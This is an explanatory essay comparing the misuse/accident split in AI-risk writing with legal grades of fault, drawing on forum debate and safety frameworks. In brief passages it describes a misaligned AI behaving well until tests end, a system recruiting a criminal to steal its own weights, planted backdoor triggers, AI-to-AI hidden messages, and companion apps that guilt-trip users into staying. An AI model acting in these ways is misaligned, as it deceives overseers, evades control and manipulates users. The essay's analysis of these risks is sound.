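# Recklessness and negligence between AI misuse and AI accident

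## The words misuse and accident, and the legal grades of fault

Writers on AI risk often classify harm by whether anybody wanted it. They call it misuse when a person uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose, and an accident when a system causes harm that neither its makers nor its users wanted. Lawyers instead grade the fault of the person who caused the harm, on a scale that runs from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence. The grade helps decide whether that person faces punishment, pays compensation or owes nothing. Both vocabularies can describe the same event, such as when a developer (the company that trains a model and decides whether to release it or use it internally) deploys a system and somebody gets hurt.

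### Where the pair comes from

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave an early technical definition of accident. They wanted to turn attention from imagined superintelligent machines to faults in practical systems, and their running example is an office cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. They define an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge when people specify the wrong objective, "are not careful about the learning process", or make other implementation errors. This definition includes carelessness. They later describe an accident more loosely as a case where the designer had a task in mind but the system produced "harmful and unexpected results". The two wordings give different results when a designer expects some harm without wanting it. For example, if testers find a danger and the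 company leaves it in the product, any resulting harm is unintended but hardly unexpected.

The misuse half of the pair owes much to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which grew out of a workshop at Oxford. It defined malicious use "loosely" as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, such as training machines to hack or turning consumer drones into weapons. It contrasted this with AI safety research, which it took to be about unintended harm. It deliberately excluded threats that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as competing groups that cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Its usage differed slightly from today's, because it described algorithmic bias as an unintentional form of misuse, so "misuse" implied intent only when qualified by "malicious".

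In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called the division between misuse and accident "a prevailing approach". They wrote that the word "misuse" directs policymakers' attention to the motives, incentives and access of a malicious person, while "accident" directs it to the competence and caution of an engineer. They thought these two categories left out a good deal, and proposed another, structural risk, for harm that comes mainly from incentives and competition among actors.

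The labels have since changed, but the division remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "malicious use" and "malfunctions", with systemic risks as a third heading, and defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has four groups: misuse, misalignment (roughly, a system acting against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks.

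It remains unsettled whether calling something an accident clears anyone of blame. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as happening despite the developers' good intentions and reasonable safety practices. By that definition, harm caused by a developer's carelessness is not an accident, and the misuse/accident pair has no other word for it. In ordinary speech, an accident can still be someone's fault. In a comment on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them.

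"Misuse" also has a broader legal meaning. The EU's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Somebody who asks a homework chatbot how many painkillers to take may be misusing it in this sense without meaning any harm. In writing on AI risk, the word normally has the narrower meaning of use by a person who wants the harm.

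### The four grades

The modern American legal scale comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed in 1962 for states to copy. It has no legal force of its own, but its influence is wide. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states whose culpability provisions reflect the Code. Section 2.02 of the Code contains the four definitions.

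A person acts with purpose when causing the result is his "conscious object", even if the result is unlikely. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss. If he kills the target, he still intended to, since otherwise anyone could attempt long shots with impunity.

Knowledge is the grade for someone who does not aim at the harm but is "practically certain" that it will follow. English lawyers call this oblique intent, and Ashton illustrates it with an example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if it explodes. English courts can treat that state of mind as sufficient for murder. The *Model Penal Code* also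 covers wilful blindness, which means avoiding facts that one suspects to be true. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not.

Recklessness matters most for what follows. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". He knows about the risk, and it is large enough and his reasons for taking it poor enough that ignoring it is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in his place. English criminal law also requires awareness. Ashton notes that a person can no longer be reckless there by creating a risk inadvertently.

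Under the *Model Penal Code*, a negligent person "should be aware" of the same kind of risk but is not. As with recklessness, the risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, and the failure to see it must be a gross deviation, here from the care of a reasonable person. The two grades differ only in whether the person notices the risk. One awkward consequence is that a company that never looks for a danger may get a milder grade than one that looks, finds it and goes ahead. The rule about high probability only partly closes that gap.

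Each grade of fault includes the less serious ones, so a prosecutor who proves purpose has also proved knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Ashton warns that recklessness and negligence can mean different things in different legal systems, or go under other names.

### Outside the scale

Strict liability is liability without proof of fault. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, describe it as the no-fault counterpart of negligence that typically attaches to a source of danger rather than to anyone's conduct. For example, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does, even if the cage was well built. The victim must still prove that the defendant or the dangerous thing caused the harm and, in common-law countries such as England and the United States, that the defendant could have foreseen at least that type of harm.

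Gross negligence means an extreme departure from reasonable care. How close it is to recklessness varies by jurisdiction. California courts apply the term to conduct far enough below the standard of care, whether or not the defendant was aware of the risk. The Texas statute on punitive damages requires actual awareness of an extreme risk, which makes gross negligence there very hard to distinguish from recklessness.

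A blameless accident is harm that occurs even though everyone involved took reasonable care. The person who caused it falls under none of the legal grades of fault and owes compensation only where the law imposes strict liability.

### Criminal fault and civil fault

In a criminal case the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can fine or imprison. In a civil case the injured person sues for compensation and generally needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The heavier consequences go with a higher grade of fault. Where a statute creates an offence without naming a state of mind, the *Model Penal Code* sets the minimum at recklessness. Legislatures can and do create offences of negligence, but they must do so expressly. They may also drop the fault requirement for the least serious offences. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements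 of Culpability* permits a conviction without any of the four grades for a "violation", the pettiest class of offence, but requires one of them for misdemeanours, felonies and murder. A company can also be a defendant, since the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of a person includes corporations where relevant.

Civil courts usually require only negligence, which they define as a failure to take reasonable care. The Model Penal Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, so conduct that counts as negligence in a claim for damages may fall well short of negligence under the Code.

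Some scholars express reasonable care as a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if *P* × *L* > *B*, where *P* is the probability of the harm, *L* the size of the loss and *B* the burden of the precaution that would have prevented it. If a review by doctors costs $2 million, and skipping it leaves a 1% chance of injuries worth $500 million, the expected loss is $5 million, so skipping the review is negligent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) replaces *B* with the expected usefulness of the activity, and anticipates that developers will argue that AI agents are useful enough to outweigh even large risks. That argument depends on the replacement. Under Hand's version, the benefits of the product as a whole hardly count, because the company could have taken the precaution and kept nearly all of them.

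The same paper predicts that courts will hold developers to the standard of professionals, which is higher than that of everyday users, and points to emerging industry norms on outside audits, risk analysis and red-teaming (hiring people to attack one's own system). A developer that follows these norms can cite them in its defense against a charge of recklessness. A court can also use them as a benchmark when judging a developer that doesn't follow them.

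Punitive damages fall between the two branches because a civil court awards them, on top of compensation, to punish and deter. American courts usually require malice or conscious indifference to other people's safety, not just ordinary negligence, though gross negligence is enough in some states.

### One chatbot, several grades

Bengio and colleagues list misleading medical advice among malfunctions, and cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions they were asked. Suppose a company tests and releases a general-purpose chatbot that sometimes recommends dangerous doses of common drugs. A user asks about a painkiller, takes the dose the chatbot recommends and dies. Each row of the table below assumes this same death.

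| What the company wanted, knew or did | Grade of fault | Misuse or accident |
|---|---|---|
| Its managers want users to come to harm, in order to ruin a business partner | Purpose | Misuse |
| Nobody wants harm, but managers are practically certain that some user will die | Knowledge | Accident, if the word means "unintended" |
| Managers read the test results, see that a user might follow such an answer, and release on schedule without a fix | Recklessness | Accident, if the word means "unintended" |
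| Nobody reads the results, in a company that markets the chatbot for health questions | Negligence under the Model Penal Code; gross negligence in many civil courts | Accident, unless the word means "blameless" |
| Staff read the results and add a filter, but test it only in English and sell the product in France as well | Ordinary civil negligence | Accident, unless the word means "blameless" |
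| Doctors review the results, staff fix and retest every fault, and the chatbot then fails in a way that nobody could have foreseen | None; the company pays only under strict liability | Accident in every sense |

The row for knowledge is open to question, because scale alone can make deaths practically certain. If one medical conversation in a million ends in a death, and users hold ten million such conversations a month, the company should expect ten deaths a month, and the chance of a month without any is about 1 in 22,000. But carmakers can be just as sure that some of their customers will die on the road, and prosecutors do not charge them with knowing homicide. The Code's definitions of recklessness and negligence include the word "unjustifiable", but its definition of knowledge does not, so a developer accused of acting knowingly would need a separate defence to rely on its product's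 benefits. In practice, a dispute over a release like this one would probably be about whether the developer was reckless.

Wilful blindness becomes relevant if the head of the product suspects that the chatbot recommends lethal doses and cancels the test that would settle the matter. If he was aware of a high probability that it does, the *Model Penal Code* treats him as knowing it. This rule covers existing facts but not future results. He therefore counts as knowing what the chatbot tells people, but that does not make him practically certain that one of them will die.

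Recklessness and negligence are harder to separate in a company than in a single person, because hundreds of people each know only part of the facts. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes looking at the firm's checking procedures. It counts a company as reckless if it knows the limits of its checks and releases a system anyway, and as negligent if it trains a diagnostic system mainly on patients from one demographic group and has built nothing that would reveal the flaw. The paper also counts releasing a high-stakes system with no validation procedure as reckless, but under the Code's wording that is true only if somebody at the company realised the risk of having none. A jury might well infer that somebody did. In an English murder trial that Ashton quotes, the judge reminded the jurors that they could not look inside the defendant's head and had to go by what he did, what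 he said and the circumstances. For a company, the evidence would be emails, test reports and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release.

Liability requires causation as well as fault. A defendant may argue that the user's choice to swallow the pills was an intervening act that broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would limit that defence to sophisticated jailbreaks, in which a user works to defeat the safeguards. On that view, the defence would not cover a case where a patient asked an honest question.

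In another version of the case, the managers take the test results seriously, but nobody can tell them how often the chatbot will give real users the dangerous answers, or how many people will act on them. This is realistic. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers often cannot anticipate specific failures or demonstrate that they will not occur. They also report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The managers do not want the harm, so the release is not misuse. They saw the danger, so it is an accident only in the sense that the harm was unintended. They are not practically certain that anyone will die. Whether they are reckless depends on whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, and nobody has measured that risk. It is therefore unclear how to classify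 a release when the developer knew of the danger but not its size.

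## The case for sorting AI harm into misuse and accident

Reckless or negligent releases of AI systems trouble lawyers more than they trouble people who sort AI harm into misuse and accident. People who use these two categories first ask whether the system did what the people running it wanted, because engineers and regulators can learn from the answer what to fix. They treat whether the managers are to blame as a separate question that can be argued later.

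Much of this defence comes from an argument on the forum LessWrong. In January 2023 the AI researcher David Krueger published *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* there, objecting that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better. The post drew 41 comments, including several from people who thought he had misunderstood the ordinary meaning of "accident".

### Whether "accident" excuses anyone

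Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, saw no reason why a person couldn't be responsible for an accident. In his comments on Krueger's post, he imagined a driver who closes his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare from his friends and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA. Nobody who hears that story thinks the driver is blameless. Byrnes also mentioned the partial meltdown of an American nuclear reactor in 1979. President Carter's commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island" assigned plenty of blame in its report. Byrnes thought people would have been outraged if Carter had named the commission after a "Surprise Unforeseeable Failure" instead.

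Other commenters appealed to how engineers use the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with industrial accidents and took it to mean a painfully obvious risk that nobody had mitigated, which is nearly the reverse of what Krueger heard in it. Erich Grunewald pointed to aviation, where people call every crash an accident even though everyone in the industry knows that crashes sometimes happen. He recalled that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines an accident as roughly an unplanned and undesired loss, which would include losses that someone foresaw.

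Rohin Shah, commenting on the Boeing 737 MAX, wrote that when a company has released a product, "accident" makes people ask why the company didn't deal with the problem. To him, "structural", the word Krueger preferred, suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. If Shah is right, Krueger's term makes developers seem less at fault than the one he wanted to replace. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" was often more accurate. Shah limited his claim to the deployment of technologies and products, and agreed that elsewhere "accident" does suggest that nobody is to blame. It is hard to say whether his claim covers a model that its developer only uses internally.

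Olivier Coutu heard the word "accident" as Krueger did. He reported that people who work in road safety are abandoning it because it sounds like something a child would say to avoid punishment after breaking a vase. Byrnes replied that the parents will probably tell the child to be more careful, which blames the child while accepting that it was an accident. That seems right, but Coutu could also rely on the weaker claim that the word reduces blame without removing it. Byrnes more or less accepted this, since he took the child to mean that he deserves much less blame than if he had smashed the vase on purpose.

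Some survey evidence suggests that most people think accidents can be prevented. Girasek (1999), in *How members of the public interpret the word accident*, reported a telephone survey of 943 randomly selected American adults. 83% associated the word with events that someone could have prevented, only 26% thought that fate controls accidents, and 4% thought that people cause them on purpose. Girasek (2023), in *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word “Accident”?*, reviewed eleven studies from seven countries. In every study, a majority of respondents, from 56% to 89%, considered injuries preventable even though the researchers had used the word "accident". Using "injury" instead in two of the studies made no difference to the answers. She concluded that the campaign against the word "accident" is based more on conviction than on evidence.

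But 71% of the people in the 1999 survey also thought that nobody can predict accidents. This supports part of Krueger's complaint, that the word makes a harm sound unpredictable. The surveys were about injuries in general, not technology companies, and an event can be preventable without being anyone's fault, so they don't show how a jury would understand the word in a case against an AI developer. Still, if a company foresaw a failure and calls it an accident, many listeners will probably be right to conclude that the company could have prevented it but wrong to conclude that it couldn't have predicted it.

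### What newcomers get wrong

Byrnes's second reason for keeping the distinction is that newcomers misunderstand which danger worries him. He is worried about an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, killing everyone when the people who turned it on did not want that. He finds that newcomers assume he must mean an AGI whose operators want it to kill everyone, even after he has corrected them many times, because a villain with a powerful weapon is easy to imagine and a machine that escapes its makers sounds like science fiction. A commenter called lc described the same misconception.

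Someone who mistakenly thinks all the danger comes from bad people will also tend to think AGI is safe as long as decent people control it. Krueger accepted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had used the distinction to correct this mistake, and that it was probably a useful simplification there, but he would rather people now spelled out what they mean.

Rob Bensinger was less attached to the words than to the concepts, which he called very natural: an AGI does something terrible, and its developers either intended this or didn't. He applied the distinction to a person who tries to become a dictator with the help of an AGI and then cannot control it. Bensinger would call the result an accident, because it doesn't matter what someone wanted to do with an AI that he is completely unable to steer. So the would-be dictator goes in the same box as a well-meaning scientist whose system escapes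 in the same way. This is sensible if the aim is to stop systems from escaping, since both people need the same technical fix. A court would want to tell them apart. (Bensinger also worried that words like "recklessness" would draw attention away from the AI and towards the developer's psychology.)

Krueger then asked him whether "intend" meant that the developers sought the outcome, or only that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. Nobody in the thread answered. If "intended" means "sought", even the deaths in the insurance bombing are an accident. If it also covers known results, everything that the law grades as knowledge stops being an accident. If it covers predictable results as well, a good deal of recklessness probably does too. The concepts may be natural, but people who agree on them can still disagree about how to classify the cases that matter most here.

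### The argument from remedies

The practical case for separating misuse from accident is that they call for different precautions. A commenter called zeshen illustrated this with guns: if an actor shoots someone after mistaking a real gun for a prop, film crews need better safety protocols, whereas a school shooting calls for legislation and security. Krueger answered that AI is very unlike guns, and that the distinction might be useful only in some very limited contexts.

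AI developers do plan this way, however. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose first author is Shah, groups the ways AI could cause harm by which precautions would work. To prevent misuse, a developer first tests whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious users, give access only to people it has vetted, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves. The police and the courts also make attacks harder to carry out and less attractive. The threat of prison may deter someone from poisoning a reservoir, but it does not deter a chatbot from misplacing a decimal point.

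For harm that nobody wants, the paper recommends other measures. Developers can supervise a model more closely during training, or release it in stages and allow higher-stakes uses only as they find and fix its faults. They can also add what the paper calls a shield, a separate program that checks each action before the AI system carries it out. Engineers used one to keep a system that cools data centres within safe operating limits.

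A precaution against one kind of harm can make the other kind worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is less likely to do something its user never wanted, but it will also follow a poisoner's instructions more faithfully. They think alignment does not in principle have to increase this risk, and that good governance and technical controls on AI systems can reduce it. This seems to be the best reason for separating misuse from accident, since a developer who kept only one figure for "AI harm" could trade one danger for the other without noticing.

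However, sorting by remedy soon requires more than two categories. The DeepMind paper divides what others call accidents into misalignment, where the AI system in some sense knows that it is causing harm its developer does not want, and mistakes, where it doesn't. Ordinary testing works well on mistakes, because the system is not trying to get past the test. A misaligned system might behave well until the test is over, so the paper recommends treating it as an untrusted insider, with monitoring and limits on what it can reach, which are also precautions against misuse. The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap and leave things out, and gives the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

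The argument from remedies is weakest when the developer already knows how to prevent the harm. Suppose testing has revealed the chatbot's dangerous answers and the engineers know how to stop them, but a manager releases it anyway to meet a deadline. Better testing won't help, because the tests already found the problem. Limiting users' access won't help much either, because the patient asked an honest question. The missing precaution is one that would make the manager delay the release, and classifying the harm as "misuse" or "accident" doesn't identify it.

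### Where current classifications put the developer's foresight

That manager's case is a useful test of the classifications now in use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes misalignment from a mistake by what the chatbot knew, and it uses "know" to cover anything present in the model or its training process. If researchers could find signs inside the model that the dose was wrong, the answer may count as misalignment. If the chatbot lacked the relevant facts, the answer was a mistake. What the manager knew doesn't affect this classification. The paper also defines both misuse and misalignment as harm that goes against the developer's intent.

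The paper twice comes close to discussing known dangers. It notes that competitive pressure, for example between armed forces, could lead people to deploy AI despite the risks. It also mentions the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where senior managers did not take concerns from lower down seriously enough, but only as an analogy for an AI system that solves a problem in parts and loses important context when combining them. This limited treatment is fine in an engineering plan, because a developer can choose its precautions without judging its own fault. It becomes a problem if policymakers treat the four areas as a complete list of what can go wrong.

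Bengio and colleagues write that in a malfunction, AI systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways". They don't specify who must find the behavior unexpected. The manager has read the test results and wouldn't be surprised by the dangerous answer, but it presumably still counts as a failure. Foresight therefore has no clear role in the category. They discuss haste separately, as a reason risks are hard to manage, and warn that the pace of development can push companies to put speed before risk management. They too say that their categories overlap and are not exhaustive.

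*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a database in which foresight has a more definite place. The database collects risks from existing classifications and labels them by cause, intent and timing. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of the risks the team could label, 35% are intentional, 35% are unintentional, and the sources of the other 30% do not make the intent clear. A risk is "intentional" if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and "unintentional" if it is an unexpected one. This is close to the broader of the two meanings that Krueger offered Bensinger. Taken literally, the definition makes the deaths on the insured aircraft intentional, along with any deaths that the chatbot's managers expected.

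The definition works less well for a harm that someone thought possible but unlikely. Suppose a manager believes there is a 5% chance that the chatbot will kill somebody. He does not expect a death, but he could hardly call one unexpected. Recklessness often involves odds like these, so a label with only two values does not fit it well.

The people who labelled the risks did not have to settle such cases, because they recorded each risk as its original authors presented it and avoided inferring intent. The equal shares therefore reflect how people write about AI risk, not how often anyone intends the harm that AI causes. Adding up the figures that Slattery and colleagues give puts about 23% of the risks down to humans acting intentionally, which is roughly what people mean by misuse, and another 20% or so down to AI systems acting unintentionally, which is the usual picture of an accident.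 Together these make up well under half of the total, although the intent was unclear for more than half of the rest. About 9% are harms that humans cause unintentionally, and a careless developer would fit best there, along with users who trust a chatbot too much.

*Astra* (2026), a newer classification, is harder to reconcile with the claim that these labels have nothing to do with blame, because it has a category for the entity responsible for a risk. If a system malfunctions because of a design flaw, the responsible entity is "the AI System". If a person causes harm on purpose, for example by making deepfakes, it is the end user. The company that designed the system is not the responsible entity in either case. Byrnes and Shah would presumably object that this misapplies the distinction, and they would be right, but Krueger was worried about this kind of misapplication.

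### What the defenders concede

Byrnes stopped treating accident and misuse as a complete list. In his exchange with Krueger, he described a war in which the generals on each side ask an AGI to help them win, and the fighting kills everyone. He wouldn't call this an accident, because the systems did what the generals asked, and he didn't want to call either side's conduct misuse. He agreed that accident and misuse are "not a good dichotomy for AGI x-risk", where x-risk means mainly the risk of human extinction. zeshen, who had offered the comparison with guns, also accepted that most AI risks come from neither accident nor misuse.

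Byrnes kept a narrower distinction, between an AGI that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does things they never wanted. Krueger doubted even this, because it would be odd to say that the designers in the war example intended to wipe out humanity. Byrnes replied that he had called the distinction "pretty solid", not "rock solid". He considered such cases exceptions and thought an AGI that seeks power and kills everyone clearly belongs on the unintended side.

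Byrnes still found it bizarre that anyone would take "accident" to imply that nobody is to blame, but since Krueger evidently did, and others probably do too, he promised to add a brief clarification where readers might misunderstand him. He went on using "accident" for every bad outcome that follows when an AGI does what its designers never wanted, however negligent or reckless they had been. Seb Farquhar, another commenter, thought that unintended disasters caused by negligence belong somewhere between accident and misuse, but Byrnes's usage has no category between the two.

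## The case for grading AI releases by fault

Krueger thought that most AI disasters would fall in the gap Farquhar had pointed out. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, he predicted "irresponsible, reckless, negligent deployment" of AI systems by people who don't want a catastrophe but stand to gain from risking one. "Reckless" and "negligent" are legal grades of fault. The post does not propose that everyone adopt the legal scale, and a commenter called Dagon complained that Krueger objected to one word without offering another. But Krueger endorsed the scale elsewhere, and other writers have also sorted AI harm by what the developer knew or cared about.

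### Krueger's premises

The argument of the post has roughly five steps:

1. Calling a disaster an accident suggests that nobody could have seen it coming.
2. Calling it misuse suggests that somebody set out to cause it and succeeded.
3. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit.
4. Unless regulation stops them, developers will therefore release systems while they see some chance of disaster, or while they fail to see one that they should have seen.
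5. Most of the risk of human extinction from AI is of this kind, which Krueger calls "structural".

If all five are true, neither word fits the disaster we should expect.

Krueger argued for the first premise at some length, but the evidence for it is mixed. Girasek's surveys partly support it, since most people thought accidents were preventable but also unpredictable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* is a better example of what bothered him, because its definition of an accident excludes harm from careless developers. It also describes accidents as harm that people or AI systems cause "without realizing the consequences", yet it says a "move fast and break things" culture makes accidents harder to prevent. A developer with that culture is careless, so the harm it causes isn't an accident by the paper's own definition. But *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*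 (2025), which notes that people often sort risks into accident and misuse, recommends better accountability mechanisms for unintentional risks. So some people who use the two categories don't think the accident category excuses anybody.

The second premise needs amending. Krueger wrote that "misuse" suggests nefarious purposes on the part of the people who research, develop or deploy the technology. In most writing on AI risk, however, the person with the nefarious purpose is a user, such as a blackmailer, and the word implies nothing about the developer's motives. This arguably strengthens Krueger's argument, because a developer may have been careless about the blackmailer, and "misuse" doesn't cover that carelessness.

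The third premise is an assertion about human nature, though a plausible one. Suppose the head of a company believes that a release has a 1% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise make him $10 billion. If he values his own life at $10 million, the risk to himself costs him $100,000, so a purely selfish man would go ahead. He doesn't want anyone else to die, but the other eight billion people bear an expected loss of 80 million lives, worth $800 trillion at the same rate. Economists call costs that fall on other people externalities, and Krueger expected developers to ignore them. His post gives no evidence that any particular developer has reasoned this way.

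For the fourth premise, the post relies on a generalisation about technologies that can harm bystanders. A more concrete example comes from Krueger's comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone. *Clarifications* describes how engineers working on Uber's self-driving car disabled an emergency brake before a fatal crash in 2018, because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious next to competitors' vehicles. It adds that "accident risk" would also describe this well. Krueger found it hard to believe that the engineers didn't realise they were making the car less safe. He thought they had put looking good ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves that it wouldn't make much difference or that their jobs left them no choice. Whittlestone's co-author agreed that the crash was not simply an accident, and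 would now say only that the word partly describes it.

If Krueger is right about what the engineers realised, and the risk was substantial, they were reckless. If they had really convinced themselves that the brake made no difference, they were at most negligent, so deceiving themselves would have lowered their grade of fault. Krueger's post does not separate these two possibilities. He writes that developers in general should have known better, which is negligence, and that some of them almost certainly did, which is recklessness or worse.

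Krueger defends the fifth premise least. He wrote that he was shocked and dismayed that more people didn't share it, but he gave no estimate and counted no cases. *Clarifications*, which he recommended to his readers as a primer, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, and concludes that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of extinction risk is structural. It also describes structural risks that involve no recklessness, in which competent and well-meaning people gradually hand control to AI systems because they can't stay competitive otherwise. Krueger's argument doesn't need this premise, though. Even if reckless and negligent releases made up only a tenth of the danger, people who sorted every disaster into accident or misuse would still misdescribe that tenth.

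### How the legal scale entered the debate

Krueger's post includes a slide on culpability that he adapted from one by Ashton. Ashton's paper on intent contains a diagram, adapted from a criminal law textbook, in which blame rises from strict liability to direct intent (his name for purpose). He was interested in the algorithm's equivalent of a state of mind. For example, traders commit an offence called spoofing if they mislead the market by placing orders they intend to cancel. If a trading program learns to do this by itself, a prosecutor needs a definition of intent that applies to programs. Ashton discussed recklessness and negligence mainly to distinguish them from intent. Krueger instead applied the scale to the people who build the system, and recklessness and negligence mattered most to his argument.

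In another comment on *Clarifications*, Krueger wrote that he had recently learned of the legal breakdown and that it seemed "a good categorization". He equated intent roughly with misuse. In his summary, oblique intent involves a known side effect, recklessness a known chance of one, and negligence a chance that the person should have known about. He kept "accident" for cases where nobody could have expected the person to know about that chance.

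This list leaves out half of the definition of recklessness, which also requires the risk to be substantial and unjustifiable. Knowing of a risk is not enough, since every surgeon and every driver knows of some chance of a bad side effect. Ashton points out that no single probability can serve as the threshold, because a one-in-200 risk of killing a person is far more serious than an equal risk of smashing a window. A prosecutor would therefore probably find it easier to prove that a developer knew of a danger than to prove that the danger was substantial and unjustifiable.

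The list's definition of "accident" also includes Krueger's first premise. Byrnes would presumably reject that definition, but he could rename the bottom grade "blameless accident" and accept the rest, so the scale doesn't depend on which definition of "accident" is used.

The order of the grades is also open to dispute. Antill (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Intentional Wrongdoing in Criminal Law*, questions the assumption that people who cause harm intentionally should face greater criminal liability than those who foreseeably risk the same harm. His doubts are mostly about homicide, and he has in mind someone who harms another person intentionally but reluctantly. If he is right, a man who would cheerfully gamble eight billion lives for $10 billion might deserve more blame than some deliberate killers. That would strengthen Krueger's claim that good intentions are no excuse.

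### Wilful indifference

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell also sorted risks by responsibility in *TASRA* (2023). They asked whose actions lead to a risk, whether those people act as one, and whether they act deliberately. Their decision tree has six end points. In the first, nobody in particular is responsible, as when trading programs from many companies interacted to produce the "flash crash" of 2010. In the second, a technology has a bigger effect than its creators expected, and in the third, it has a worse one. The fourth is wilful indifference, and the last two are weaponisation by criminals and by states.

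Critch and Russell illustrate wilful indifference with a fictional company, X-corp, whose automated testing system learns that it can attract users by getting them to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that the company has inadequate checks, but it keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an outside audit, but the auditors can't make sense of the system, no regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible, and they find no fault. Critch and Russell therefore want AI systems that people can interpret, and continual examination of the kind that food and drug companies undergo, so that indifferent creators have fewer opportunities to ignore the harm their systems cause.

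Some real companies may already be close to this. The blogger chorrocks, in *Virtual Intelligence and the Accountability Chain*, describes an audit by Harvard Business School researchers of the six most downloaded companion apps, which sell conversation with an artificial friend. In more than a third of 1,200 farewells, the app replied with a message meant to stop the user from leaving, such as an appeal to guilt. In an experiment with more than 3,000 adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to fourteen times, and the users who stayed longest reported anger, not enjoyment. The essay describes a hypothetical meeting at one of these companies where a researcher presents the findings, somebody says the engagement numbers are good, and nobody makes a decision. Under the essay's definitions, a company that never considered such effects is negligent, and it becomes reckless,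 even if its app has not changed, when it learns of a specific pattern of harm and carries on.

Indifference, as Critch and Russell describe it, is a lack of concern about moral consequences, whereas recklessness in law depends on what a person knew and did. An engineer who worries about a danger and ships the product anyway isn't indifferent, but may well be reckless. Another problem is that their tree assigns each risk to a single end point. If a criminal makes a delivery drone carry explosives, the risk goes under criminal weaponisation, whether the manufacturer had secured the software carefully or ignored ten warnings.

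### Ngo's separate objection

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) suggested dropping the closely related distinction between misuse and misalignment, though for other reasons. He argued that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them mainly by telling them to act autonomously, and that after that first instruction, events will look much the same as if the system had started by itself.

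He thought the technical precautions largely overlap too. Developers can use many of the same tools to watch users for suspicious requests and AI systems for suspicious actions. Finding out whether a model will suddenly stop behaving well is a similar problem whether the model developed this tendency in training or a saboteur planted a hidden trigger. And an AI sending another AI a secret message that makes it misbehave is technically much like a person jailbreaking it.

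On governance, Ngo argued that each category lumps together very different dangers. He thought states were responsible for most of the worst biological weapons, although people usually discuss these weapons as a misuse problem, in which terrorists build them with openly released models. A state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes a model, so against states, open release might help defence more than attack. Similarly, a misaligned system on a lone server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that runs throughout a major military. Ngo proposed talking instead about a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. He said it usually doesn't matter whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

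*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* separates misuse from accidents because they call for different precautions. The arguments for and against this separation both seem partly right. Monitoring helps against both kinds of harm, but vetting customers does little to prevent a system from going wrong when a trustworthy customer uses it.

Ngo's proposal is less helpful for judging developers. A company that releases a model with weak safeguards to meet a deadline isn't trying to grab power, so it isn't part of a misaligned coalition, however reckless it was. A court also has to know who was in charge to decide whom to punish. But if Ngo is right that investigators may struggle to tell misuse from misalignment, that is a reason to judge the developer separately. Investigators may never find out whether a gang or an AI agent chose to attack a hospital, but they can still ask whether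 the company should have tested the agent better.

### What the system did and how much the developer was at fault

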